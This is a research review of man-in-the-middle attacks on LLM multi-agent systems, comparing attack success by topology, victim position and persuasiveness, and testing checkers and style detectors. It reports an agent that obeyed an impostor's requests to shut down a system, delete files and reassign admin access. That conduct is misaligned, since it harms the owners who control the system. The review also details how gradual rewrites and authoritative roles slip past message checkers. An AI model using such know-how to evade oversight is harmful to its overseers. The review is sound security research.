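The main results and a later test of different victim positions share 16 combinations of collection, framework, topology, victim and goal. The two sets of figures should match for all 16, but they differ for six.

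| Tasks | Framework and topology | Goal | Main results | Position test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | CAMEL, tree | Targeted | 48.7% | 68.2% |
| MMLU biology | CAMEL, complete | Targeted | 68.2% | 48.7% |
| HumanEval | AutoGen, tree | Targeted | 90.4% | 97.4% |
| HumanEval | CAMEL, tree | Targeted | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| HumanEval | CAMEL, complete | Targeted | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| HumanEval | CAMEL, complete | Denial of service | 95.8% | 82.4% |

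The two biology figures are clearly swapped between the main results and the position test. The test of persuasiveness repeats the position test's values. But the physics questions in the main results support the main biology figures, since the attack on CAMEL also succeeded less often in the tree (52.3 per cent of tasks) than in the complete network (72.6 per cent). It is unclear from the published numbers which version is correct, so the biology results can't show whether a tree or a complete network protects CAMEL agents better.

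The description of the position test also misstates the gain from attacking a parent agent in the tree rather than a child. It gives the gain as about 15 per cent on biology questions, but the accompanying figures show 27 and 28 percentage points.

He and colleagues also do not report how many times they ran each test or how much the results varied between runs, so small differences between settings are weak evidence of a real difference. At least some of the rates appear to be averages of several runs, because no whole number of successes out of HumanEval's 164 problems gives 90.4 per cent.

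The broad result holds despite these conflicts. If all six main figures were replaced with those from the position test, the lowest success rate for each goal would not change, and the rate would still exceed 80 per cent in 23 of the 32 denial-of-service settings.

### Results from an older generation of models

Developers have since moved on from the models in these tests. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining general-purpose versions there on 14 January 2027.

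The success rates are hard to extrapolate to newer models. The model comparison suggests newer agents should resist the attack better, but an attacker can use a newer model too. The reimplementation in *MIRROR* shows the attack still works against at least one 2026 model, Google's Gemma 4.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of the attack on systems that mixed several more recent models, including three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The attack made wrong answers more common under all five existing methods tested for combining the agents' responses. However, two of the ten agents in the affected group were malicious and sent the false responses themselves. The test therefore measured the effect of compromised agents, so it does not show how often an honest GPT-5.6 agent would follow an instruction inserted into the messages it receives.

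## How much damage does one compromised link do?

One compromised link can do almost no harm or decide the final result. In *MESA*'s customer-service tests, tampering with a single link turned a correct decision into a wrong one about 35 per cent of the time when five agents formed a chain, and about 10 per cent of the time when every agent could message every other. The damage depends partly on how many later agents the altered message reaches, whether unaltered information arrives by another path, and how close the link is to the final decision. Topology alone doesn't reliably predict the damage, because the same topology has given opposite results in different software.

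### Three factors in the library

Suppose the second agent in the town library sends its chair figure to the third agent, which places the order, and also to a fourth, which books a van, and a fifth, which plans the seating. An interceptor who changes the count before it reaches the second agent spoils all three tasks, while one who changes the figure on its way to the third agent spoils only the order.

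Now suppose the first agent also sends its count to the third agent. If the interceptor changes only the second agent's copy, the third agent receives an unaltered count of 48 guests and a request for 54 chairs, which is more chairs than the guests need. The extra link helps only if the third agent compares the two messages and the interceptor doesn't control both links.

Closeness to the decision matters because it determines how many agents can still catch the mistake. A false count sent to the second agent has to get past two agents, either of which might question it, while one sent straight to the third agent has to get past only that agent. In a chain, a link near the start therefore affects more agents but also gives more of them a chance to object.

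### When nobody else has the information

*MESA* measured these effects most directly, by corrupting one link at a time. Its customer-service system had five agents: one talked to the customer, one read the order database, one covered company policy, one handled transactions and one supervised. Together they had to approve or deny refunds, exchanges and repairs in 20 invented cases. An attack counted as successful if the system failed a case it had handled correctly without interference.

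The rates of 35 per cent for the chain and 10 per cent for the complete network are averages over all links and several models. A chain of five agents has only four links and a complete network has 20, so a single link in the chain carries a larger share of the traffic.

The same researchers also ran debates in which identical agents discussed a general-knowledge or arithmetic question, and the attack's average success rate reached only about 7 per cent. Every debater had the question and could work out the answer for itself. In the customer-service system, only the database agent could see the customer's order, so the other agents had nothing to check its report against if an interceptor changed it. A topology's safety therefore depends on what each agent already knows as well as on who can message whom.

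In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) simulated a chain in which the final agent saw only a corrupted worker's report. Five models that almost never made the worker's error on their own repeated it in 751 of 757 trials. The fault was in the worker rather than a link, but a tampered link that delivered the same report would leave the final agent with the same information.

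Damage was also uneven within each customer-service system. The most damaging fifth of links accounted for 59 per cent of successful attacks. To predict which links these would be, the researchers removed each link in turn, or replaced its messages with empty filler, and checked how often the system failed. Adding either test to measures of the graph's shape greatly improved the prediction. The number of steps between the link and the final decision made the prediction slightly worse when added, possibly because a link right next to the decision can carry information that the deciding agent already has.

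The sender mattered too. Agents treated reports from the database as facts and were more sceptical of messages from the agent that talked to customers. The most damaging links were often those from internal agents such as the supervisor, where attacks succeeded about 70 per cent of the time when the agents formed a ring. An outsider cannot reach those links by writing to customer service or editing a database record, and has to intercept the messages or take over an agent instead.

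### Speaking last or higher up

He et al. tested how the victim's position affects the attack by moving the interceptor from one agent to another in the same system. In the tree, they compared a child with a parent. In the complete network, where three agents speak in a fixed order before a judge model gives the answer, they compared the second speaker with the third. The table gives success rates for AutoGen.

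| Victim | Biology, targeted | Programming, targeted | Biology, denial of service | Programming, denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in a tree | 40.7% | 97.4% | 93.7% | 83.9% |
| Parent in a tree | 67.4% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 88.5% |
| Second speaker | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| Third speaker | 95.3% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 90.6% |

Position made a large difference only to the targeted attack on biology questions. Moving the attack from a child to a parent raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, and moving it from the second speaker to the third raised the rate by 51. In the other three columns, the gain was always less than five points. Those attacks already succeeded against the less influential victim, so targeting a more influential one could raise the rate only slightly.

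The third speaker's advantage as a target fits the idea that other agents have less chance to correct a later speaker. If the interceptor misleads the second speaker, the third can still defend the original answer before the judge decides. Similarly, in the tree, a child's false claim has to survive a discussion with the other child, a summary and a discussion between the parents, while a misled parent takes part directly in the final discussion. The other parent still has an honest report from its own children, which may be why the attack on a parent succeeded less often than the attack on the third speaker.

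The biology results for CAMEL show the same pattern, although the study reports two conflicting sets of figures. In both sets, moving the attack to the parent or the third speaker raised the success rate by at least 28 points.

In the complete network, the interceptor controls both of the victim's incoming links, so these tests don't strictly measure the damage from one compromised link. If the interceptor controlled only one, the victim would still receive an unaltered message from the other agent, and the attack might succeed less often.

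*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) also found that position has a large effect, in this case the position of a compromised agent. In a star network, where the outer agents exchange messages only with a central one, a persistent malicious agent's attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time from the centre and 24 per cent from the edge. In a complete network, where every agent talks to every other, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time. An interceptor would need to control all the central agent's outgoing links to send the same false messages, so the 65 per cent is not an estimate for one link.

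### MetaGPT and ChatDev

He et al. also attacked two existing systems that write software by imitating a company. MetaGPT passes the work from a product manager to an architect, a project manager, an engineer and finally a tester. ChatDev divides the work into phases, such as deciding what to build and writing the code, and has two agents discuss each phase. The attacker again tried to add the file-listing function to the finished program.

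The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and SoftwareDev, a collection of larger projects from MetaGPT's developers, of which only the public ones were available.

| System and victim | SoftwareDev | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, product manager | 100.0% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| MetaGPT, architect | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| MetaGPT, project manager | 100.0% | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| MetaGPT, engineer | 100.0% | 75.7% | 80.4% |
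| ChatDev, chief product officer (CPO) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ChatDev, chief executive (CEO) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ChatDev, chief technology officer (CTO) | 45.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| ChatDev, programmer | 63.6% | 60.1% | 69.3% |

He et al. attribute MetaGPT's high rates to its chain structure and its lack of any step that monitors or corrects messages. They did not attack the tester, because it cannot change the code.

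On HumanEval and MBPP, the engineer was the least effective target even though it writes the code, so authority over the agents that produce the result can matter more than closeness to it. The study gives no reason, but a false requirement that enters earlier may look more legitimate to the engineer because it is already part of the official design.

In ChatDev, the attack failed completely against the CPO and CEO. He et al. traced this to ChatDev's code, which sets a goal and a permitted output for each phase. While the agents analyse the user's demand, for example, they may discuss only the product's modality (the form it should take), so a request for an extra function would not fit. The CTO and programmer take part in the coding phase, where such a request fits the task.

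Compromised links to the CPO and CEO could still do damage despite the zeros, because the study counted an attack as successful only if the extra function appeared in the finished program. An interceptor might persuade the CPO to choose the wrong kind of product, and this test would not have counted that damage. Similarly, if the library's first agent could send only a number, an interceptor couldn't add a false instruction about two chairs per guest but could still change 48 to 84.

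### Is the chain the weakest topology?

He and colleagues call the chain the most vulnerable topology. An altered message directly affects every agent after the victim, and the honest agents cannot discuss it with each other. Complete networks and trees resisted their targeted attacks on multiple-choice questions better. Attacks succeeded most often against the chain in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered two frameworks, two attack goals and four question sets. In the other four, all on programming tasks, attacks succeeded most often against the complete network, by less than three percentage points.

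*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had also found that chains were the least resilient. It introduced mistakes into six existing systems and measured how far their scores fell. One method, AutoInject, resembles an interceptor that doesn't use a persuasive argument. It takes the messages one agent sends and has a language model replace some lines or sentences with plausible errors. By default, it alters every message from that agent and a fifth of the lines in each. The other method, AutoTransform, rewrites the agent's role description so that it makes the mistakes itself.

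They sorted the systems into three structures. In a linear system, messages travel one way. In a flat system, all agents talk to each other. A hierarchical system adds to this discussion a higher-level agent that gives instructions or makes the final judgement. According to the paper's latest version, from May 2025, scores on a 100-point scale fell by an average of 23.7 points in linear systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. These averages cover both methods, two GPT models and four kinds of task.

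AutoInject is the more relevant method here because it leaves the agents intact. The table shows how many points it cost each structure.

| Structure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 | 23.0 | 35.1 |
| Flat | 14.1 | 7.0 | 40.2 |
| Hierarchical | 4.9 | 3.8 | 20.5 |

Hierarchical systems did best with all three models, but flat systems did worse than linear ones with Llama. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer, which makes one agent's error easier to correct.

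The comparison mixes structure with other differences, because each structure is represented by two ready-made systems with their own roles, prompts and numbers of agents. One of the "flat" systems has only two agents. A cleaner test used four agents in both versions, with a single leader in one and a complete network in the other. On mathematics problems, AutoInject reduced the leader version's score from 36% to 28% and the complete network's from 28% to 16%. The test had only 50 problems, so the drops were four and six problems, a difference too small to settle the question.

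Some systems improved when AutoInject added errors. An obvious mistake prompted another agent to ask for a correction, and the agent making the correction also fixed an older mistake. A deliberate interceptor would try to avoid such obvious errors.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compared the same three structures on the same tasks while messages got lost, arrived incomplete or carried false content, and found no advantage for hierarchies. Flat systems completed 53.0 per cent of the affected tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential systems and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how errors enter and spread, attributes the flat systems' success to an alternative path that preserved the evidence. A hierarchy helps only if it gives the deciding agent such a path.

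The flat systems' advantage was much smaller for silent failures, which the system does not notice and which an interceptor would most like to cause. In the runs where the researchers could tell whether the system had noticed a problem, 32.1 per cent failed under the flat structure and about 95 per cent under each of the others. But 51.6 per cent of the flat failures were silent, compared with only about 18 per cent of the others. Multiplying these figures gives silent failures in roughly 17 per cent of runs under all three structures. Nearly all the flat structure's silent failures came from false or incomplete content. An extra path can replace a missing message, but it gives less protection against a plausible false one if nobody notices the conflict.

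### A reimplementation that reversed the ranking

In October 2026, *MIRROR* reimplemented the attack on Gemma 4 31B and found a different ranking. It ran the attack without any safeguards before testing its own defence. The next table compares its multiple-choice results with those of the targeted attacks by He and colleagues. He and colleagues' two figures are for biology and physics.

| Topology | AutoGen, He and colleagues | AutoGen, *MIRROR* | CAMEL, He and colleagues | CAMEL, *MIRROR* |
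|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1%, 87.6% | 20.1% | 81.7%, 77.4% | 89.8% |
| Tree | 40.7%, 45.4% | 57.9% | 48.7%, 52.3% | 1.4% |
| Complete | 43.9%, 50.9% | 83.7% | 68.2%, 72.6% | 26.6% |
| Random | 51.5%, 40.8% | 78.2% | 52.4%, 61.2% | 3.1% |

In AutoGen, the chain went from the most vulnerable topology to the least, and the complete network became the most vulnerable. In CAMEL, the chain remained the most vulnerable by a wide margin. It was also the most vulnerable on CAMEL's programming tasks, with attack success rates of 59.1 per cent on HumanEval and 54.1 per cent on MBPP, while no other topology exceeded 37.8 per cent. AutoGen's programming results can't be used to compare topologies, because the attack succeeded in every task under all four.

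Four differences make it impossible to say why the two studies disagree:

- **The model.** He and colleagues used GPT-4o, while *MIRROR* used Gemma 4 31B for these tests. The two models may differ in how readily they follow an inserted instruction or defend an earlier answer.
- **The questions.** *MIRROR* used 707 science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions from MMLU, not just biology and physics. Agents may find it easier to notice a false answer in some subjects than in others.
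- **The attack code.** *MIRROR*'s attacker also copies the format of the message it intercepts, so that the receiving software can still read the altered version. This could prevent failures that have nothing to do with persuasion.
- **The definition of success.** He and colleagues counted an answer only if it had shifted by four letters. *MIRROR* counted final outputs that the manipulation had made incorrect. If the attack confused the agents into changing A to C, for example, only *MIRROR*'s definition would include it.

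*MIRROR* itself treats the size of its undefended rates as "indicative" because they depend on the rebuilt attack.

But none of these differences explains the contrast within *MIRROR*. Its AutoGen and CAMEL tests used the same model, questions, attack and definition, yet the chain's success rate was 20.1 per cent in one and 89.8 per cent in the other. The framework, or how the researchers built each topology in it, must have changed the result. *MIRROR* does not identify the cause, but concludes that one cannot infer a system's robustness from its communication structure.

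One possible explanation is that a complete network has two opposing effects. It gives the agents more honest messages to compare, but it also lets a misled agent address all the others directly. Which effect is stronger could depend on the order in which agents speak and how the framework chooses a final answer. Neither study varied these separately, so this is a conjecture.

MetaGPT gave more consistent results. *MIRROR* reports that the attack succeeded in 90 per cent of HumanEval tasks and all MBPP tasks when MetaGPT ran as a chain of three agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4o, He and colleagues had recorded success rates of 75.7 to 98.3 per cent on HumanEval and 80.4 to 99.2 per cent on MBPP, depending on the victim. MetaGPT was highly vulnerable with both models and both versions of the attack. Neither team tested it with a different topology, so these results do not show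 how much of the weakness comes from the chain.

The AutoGen results contradict the claim that chains are always weakest. The evidence for the three factors is better, because several studies changed the interceptor's position or the available paths while keeping the model and task the same. That evidence is strongest for the effect of honest information arriving by another path. It is weaker for the effect of closeness to the decision, because MetaGPT's engineer was harder to exploit than the agents before it.

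The ranking of links within one workflow may also be more stable than the ranking of topologies. *MESA* rebuilt its customer-service system in LangGraph, another agent framework, with the same roles, tasks and topologies. The links that its method had ranked as most critical still tended to be the ones where attacks succeeded most often. An operator deciding which link to protect can therefore learn more by removing or blanking each link in the actual system than by looking up whether chains or trees did better in a published test.

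## Do receiving agents notice that a message does not fit its sender?

No work published up to December 2026 appears to have tested directly whether agents notice that a message does not fit its sender. Such a test would show an agent a sender's genuine earlier messages, add a forged one under the same name, and count how often the agent suspected forgery. It would also need new genuine messages, including some in which the sender changes its mind, to count false alarms. Related experiments suggest that agents mostly judge whether a message is convincing, and that a sender's good record can make a false message in its name more likely to succeed.

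### What would count as noticing?

Suppose the second agent in the town library receives "84 guests" instead of "48 guests". It could react in three useful ways:

- It could warn that someone may have changed the first agent's message.
- It could ask the first agent to confirm the number.
- It could refuse to order chairs for 84 people because the room seats only 60.

Only the warning shows that the agent considered forgery. A request for confirmation is ambiguous, because an agent that suspected a typing error might also ask for one. The refusal is even weaker evidence, since the agent would reject the same number if the first agent had miscounted. ChatDev's phase rules, which did not allow for an extra function in the early phases, similarly stopped some attacks without any agent identifying a forgery.

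An agent that notices that a message does not fit its sender can alert an operator or use another route if it suspects that the link has been compromised. If it suspects a mistake instead, it will probably ask for a correction over the same link, where the interceptor can write the answer.

### What can the receiver compare?

The evidence available to a receiving agent depends on the topology. The table covers the four set-ups from the original attack study, assuming agents have no memory of earlier tasks.

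| Topology | Earlier messages from the same sender | Can the receiver ask the sender to confirm? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, one pass | None | No, because messages travel one way |
| Tree | Several within a discussion, but only a summary from child to parent | Within a discussion, but a parent cannot ask a child |
| Complete | One from each earlier round | Yes |
| Random | Depends on the links drawn for the task | Only if links run both ways |

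In a one-pass chain, the second agent can compare the message only with the sender's role, the expected format and its own knowledge of the task. A memory of earlier tasks would help. If previous readings at the library had always drawn 40 to 55 people, a count of 84 would stand out, although a popular author could also explain it.

An agent in a debate has more evidence to check a message against. It can compare the sender's latest answer, reasoning and style with those in earlier rounds, and it can see how other agents respond to the sender. If a third agent praises the first agent for choosing option A, but the second agent has received option E under the first agent's name, the discrepancy more likely arose on the link between the first two agents than in the first agent's reasoning.

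This evidence is useful only if some of it is genuine. The interceptor in the original study controls every message the victim receives from other agents, so it could also change the third agent's praise. If it rewrites every message from the start, the victim has no genuine messages from the sender to compare them with. A break in style or opinion appears only if the interceptor starts later or alters only some messages.

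The software around the agents does little to help them notice a mismatched sender. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that identify an agent by its position in the workflow. When a step fails and the coordinating program retries it, the program accepts whatever process answers from that position. In 45 recorded runs, agents repeated tool calls after errors without checking that the retry had reached the same endpoint.

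Agents can catch an impostor when they have an identifier to compare. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which someone on the chat service Discord changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent saw that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a different channel, it accepted the same false name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access. An interceptor would be harder to catch this way, because the altered message keeps the real sender's identifier.

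### Why an honest change of mind can look like a forgery

Agents debate to correct each other, so a sender that reverses its answer may simply have learned something. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose an interceptor forges 10 of every 1,000 messages in a debate, and each forgery reverses the sender's previous answer. Honest agents reverse their answers in 10 per cent of their messages. The 990 honest messages then contain 99 reversals, so the probability that a given reversal is a forgery is

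P(forged | reversal) = 10 / (10 + 99) ≈ 9%

An agent that treated every reversal as a forgery would catch all 10 forged messages, but it would also make 99 false accusations.

A style check could improve these odds. If it flagged 80 per cent of the forged reversals and 5 per cent of the honest ones, it would flag 8 forgeries and about 5 honest messages, so a flagged reversal would have about a 62 per cent chance of being forged. If the interceptor imitated the sender so well that the check flagged 5 per cent of both groups, that chance would return to 9 per cent.

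Likewise, a good explanation for why a sender changed its mind is reassuring only if honest agents give good explanations more often than interceptors do, and a language model can easily write one for a false answer.

An agent's behaviour can also change because its operator has replaced its model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, found that loading the same persona, memory and rules onto a new model did not guarantee the same decisions. Every model they tested claimed to comply fully with its policy, yet their decisions under pressure differed. Another agent could therefore notice a real change in a colleague's behaviour, ask about it and receive a sincere but mistaken assurance that nothing had changed.

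### What the published attack shows about acceptance

He and colleagues give indirect evidence about how readily agents accept altered messages. They say the complete network was more resistant to changed answers because open discussion allows honest agents to "detect and challenge malicious requests". *MIRROR* reports the reverse ranking in AutoGen, which suggests that discussion does not always help.

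The agents that object may never have received a forged message, because the interceptor tampers only with messages to the victim. If they reject the victim's changed answer, they have caught an error the victim made after it was misled.

The test of different victim positions supports this reading. On biology questions in AutoGen's complete network, the attack nearly always succeeded against the third speaker but less than half the time against the second. The shifted letter was very unlikely to appear in the final answer unless the victim used it, so the third speaker must rarely have resisted. If the second speaker was about as easy to mislead, most of the resistance must have come from the other agents or from the judge model that chose the final answer.

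He and colleagues also varied how persuasive the attack was. They wrote three sets of instructions for the attacking model, and GPT-4o rated each set on logic, evidence, attitude and the authority of the claimed role. In the targeted attack, the weakest set had the attacking model pose as a security-conscious agent, the middle one as a cybersecurity expert and the strongest as a product manager with non-negotiable requirements. The table gives the success rates on biology questions in AutoGen.

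| Attack and topology | Least persuasive | Middle | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, tree | 19.5% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| Targeted, complete | 13.6% | 30.3% | 43.9% |
| Denial of service, tree | 79.8% | 85.2% | 93.7% |
| Denial of service, complete | 74.1% | 80.8% | 94.9% |

Success also rose at each step in CAMEL. The pattern shows that the same request is more likely to take effect when it comes with more authority and better arguments. It doesn't show which difference mattered, because the versions differed in several ways at once. Another limitation is that GPT-4o rated the instructions to the attacking model, not the messages that model wrote.

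A fellow debater could plausibly be security-conscious, but it would have no obvious reason to announce that it was the platform's product manager. Yet attacks succeeded roughly twice as often in the tree, and three times as often in the complete network, with the product manager role as with the security-conscious one. If the strange role made any agent suspicious, the added authority more than offset that suspicion.

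None of these figures measures whether agents recognized forged messages, because He and colleagues scored only the final output. An attack could fail because an agent suspected tampering on the link, because it disagreed with the answer, or because the judge chose the other agents' answer. An attack could also succeed even though an agent voiced suspicion before complying. To measure recognition, someone would have to read the conversations and count each reaction separately.

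### When a good record helps the interceptor

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a direct test, in *Epistemic Context Learning*. They gave a model four other agents' answers to five earlier questions. One agent had always been right and the other three always wrong. The model summarised each agent's record, then received that summary, a new question and the agents' answers to it.

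In a variation called Flip, the agent with the perfect record then gave a wrong answer. The next table shows the results on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, when the agents gave answers without their reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy without other agents | Reliable agent still right | Reliable agent suddenly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
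| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash did 39 percentage points worse than it did alone. It could apparently have answered many of these questions correctly, but followed the trusted agent instead. GPT-5-mini was much harder to mislead. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it relied more on checking the answers itself.

An interceptor could exploit the same trust by waiting until a sender had built up a good record. But the test measured only accuracy, not whether the model suspected forgery. The model also had little chance to notice a change in style, because it no longer saw the original history when it answered the new question.

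Smaller models made less use of the record. In an earlier test with two other agents, Zhou and colleagues trained two models with three billion parameters each, which saw the history and the new question together. Reversing which agent was right changed accuracy by no more than 11 points. The models seemed to judge the current answers and largely ignore which agent had been reliable. This made them less vulnerable to misplaced trust but left them little basis for noticing when a message was out of character.

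Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much agents would pay to check each other. Four agents play a game in which each holds one part of a password. An agent can spend a coin to check another agent's part, and it dies if it submits a wrong password. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script.

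When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60 to 85 per cent fewer checks of the whole team than the same models did without memory of earlier games. GPT-5.1, for example, made 0.4 checks per game instead of 2.8. A forged message that arrived after a run of such games would face much less scrutiny than one that arrived at the start.

The models became more careful after the scripted agent made mistakes. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their suspicion on that agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the whole team more, including agents that had never made an error. Here the scripted agent was at fault. If an interceptor had caused the errors, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have blamed an honest sender, and the Claude models would have suspected its colleagues too. Neither response would have identified the link between the agents as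 the source of the errors.

Chen's results come from simple arithmetic puzzles, with only five to ten runs for each condition with memory. They also show that constant checking can be harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost six times per game even when its partner was always right. In the games where the partner sometimes failed, 99 per cent of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password.

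Some proposed defences keep a similar record outside the agents. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that agents treat all incoming messages equally, and propose a system that scores each message and adds the score to its sender's record. If an attacker rewrote a message in transit, a low score would count against the purported sender. The system would also miss a well-written message that didn't sound like its sender, because it rates qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

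### Can writing style give a forgery away?

Language models have recognisable writing habits, so a receiver might notice if another model took over a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) tested this with classifiers, separate programs trained to identify which model wrote a text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the first four replies in a conversation, and a cheaper model then continued under its name.

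A replacement model was harder to detect when it took over partway through a conversation than when it had written the whole conversation, because it picked up the style of the earlier replies. The strongest classifier recognised that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was not Sonnet in 97 per cent of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72 per cent after a handover. For Claude Haiku 5.5, from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87 to 54 per cent. The classifier wrongly flagged between 6 and 10 per cent of genuine replies. The effect was smaller when the original model was GPT-6.1 Sol, with detection of DeepSeek falling from 98 to 92 per cent.

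An interceptor that reads a conversation before writing into it might match its style without trying to, as Tian's replacement models did. Those models wrote complete replies, but an interceptor could instead change one figure in a genuine message, which would give a style classifier almost nothing to detect.

A long conversation history can also make an honest sender look suspicious. Tian asked models in long conversations for random choices, such as a coin flip or a digit, and compared their answers with the same models' answers in new conversations. This test wrongly flagged Sonnet in 28 per cent of the long conversations and Gemma 3 27B in all of them. Asking a model to identify itself was no better, since DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations.

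Tian had more success with a comparison that takes the history into account. An auditor sends the same conversation to the genuine model several times and checks whether the suspicious reply stands out among the new ones. After four replies, this method caught 81 per cent of the conversations with a replacement model and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of those without one. A receiving agent would find the method hard to copy because it would have to know which model the sender used and have access to the sender's system prompt and private memory, which also shape what the sender writes.

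These detectors are specialised programs, and ordinary language models seem to be much worse at the task. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which model family had written a text. The models were right in 33.8 per cent of cases when the model that wrote the text was released before their own training data ended, and in 14.9 per cent when it was newer. Many models recognised over 90 per cent of the texts from their own family. That ability would not help much in a system whose agents all use the same model, because an interceptor could use that model too.

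Dedicated tools may be better at detecting imitations of individual writers. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that language models imitating particular human authors could not consistently deceive authorship verification programs. This finding may not extend to agents, because two agents running on the same model may differ only in their instructions, whereas human authors have personal habits that a model may struggle to copy.

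In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) added fake messages between agents to hide a system's topology from spies. The fakes matched the supposed sender's role, style and output format. The researchers then asked a language model to pick out the fakes from the full sequence of messages. Its F1 score was 0.39, barely better than guessing. F1 combines the share of fakes found with the share of flagged messages that were fake, and a perfect score is 1. The model also misclassified many genuine messages.

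That model was an outside judge that saw the whole conversation, while a receiving agent sees only its own messages and has a task to complete. But Cheung and colleagues designed their fakes to leave the system's answers unchanged. An interceptor's message has to change the outcome, so its content may give the receiver a reason for suspicion even when its style does not.

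## Can a separate checker catch altered messages?

A separate checker can catch many altered messages, but it often misses small changes that look like ordinary work. In the most direct test, a checker missed about a fifth of the original attack's denial-of-service messages and about three quarters of gradual rewrites that stayed close to the original wording. A judge in a 2026 study stopped nearly every attack, but with one framework it also blocked up to 44.2 per cent of honest outputs. Newer methods that read a model's internal signals or trace an error back through the system look more promising, but their designers tested most of them on compromised agents rather than tampered links.

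### What a checker can see

A checker reads a message and decides whether to deliver it. Most checkers are language models told to look for problems, while others are small programs that score a measurable property of the text. The problems a checker can find depend on what it receives along with the message. Suppose a checker inspects the altered count in the town library, "84 guests".

| The checker receives | What it could notice |
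|---|---|
| The message alone | Nothing, because the sentence is ordinary |
| The message and the task | That 84 people won't fit, if the task mentions the room's 60 seats |
| The message, the task and the sender's role | Nothing more, because the first agent's job is to report such counts |
| The whole transcript | A conflict with 48, if the transcript includes the message as the first agent wrote it |

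A transcript compiled from the receiving agents' records would contain only 84, so even the last checker could miss the change.

A separate checker can catch an altered message only if it reads the message after the interceptor has handled it. If the checker runs at the sender's end of the link, it approves the genuine text and never receives the altered version. If a dishonest relay runs the checker, the relay can alter the message after the check.

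Giving a checker more context doesn't guarantee that it will catch fake messages. Cheung and colleagues asked a language model to find them, and it barely did better than guessing even though it read the full sequence. A simpler filter, which removed the messages least similar to the task, did not reliably find the fakes either.

### One checker against five attacks

In a study published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Yan and colleagues ran the same checker on five attacks. The checker and the agents all used Llama 3.1 70B. The checker received the task, one message and a profile of the sender, but no earlier messages, so it could not detect a sudden change in the sender's position. It judged whether the message fitted the sender, whether it was relevant to the task and whether it contained anything malicious, then answered 1 for suspicious or 0 for legitimate.

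One of the five attacks was MAST, the researchers' own method. It trains a model to plan small changes over several rounds, keep each altered message close to the original and sometimes skip a round. In one example, MAST inserted a false statement about capacitors into two agents' physics explanations and then stopped altering messages. The error kept spreading, and two of the three agents ended with the wrong answer.

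The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the 18 combinations of three topologies and six sets of tasks. The averages weight each combination equally.

| Attack | Messages that escaped the checker | Average escape rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, denial of service | 12.1–31.9% | 21.0% | 62.2–84.6% |
| Original attack, targeted | 29.6–48.5% | 35.9% | 47.6–81.8% |
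| A malicious agent argues for a false answer | 40.3–69.8% | 55.2% | 22.6–62.6% |
| AutoInject, which inserts plausible errors | 61.7–76.9% | 67.9% | 16.6–36.5% |
| MAST's gradual rewrites | 67.5–82.6% | 73.9% | 71.8–95.3% |

An attack counted as successful if the attacker's goal appeared in the final output. MAST chose its own goal for each task, while the original attack had a fixed one, so the gap in success rates is partly due to MAST's goals being easier.

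On average, MAST's messages escaped the checker only six percentage points more often than those of AutoInject, which has no training in stealth. AutoInject's messages escaped more often than MAST's in three of the 18 combinations. Training did help MAST, since only 48 to 56 per cent of its messages escaped without it.

The checker gets several chances to catch an attack that unfolds over several rounds. If each altered message has a 73.9 per cent chance of escaping detection, and the checker's decisions are independent, three altered messages will all escape only about 40 per cent of the time. The study's success rates do not reflect this effect. In all 18 combinations, MAST succeeded more often than its messages escaped detection, so the checker evidently recorded its verdicts without blocking any messages.

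Yan and colleagues do not report how many honest messages the checker passed, which makes the escape rates hard to interpret. If it passed 99 per cent of them, it was detecting about a quarter of MAST's rewrites, but if it passed only 75 per cent, it was barely distinguishing rewrites from honest messages. They also write that the checker examined "all the communication messages" but do not state whether the score includes unaltered ones.

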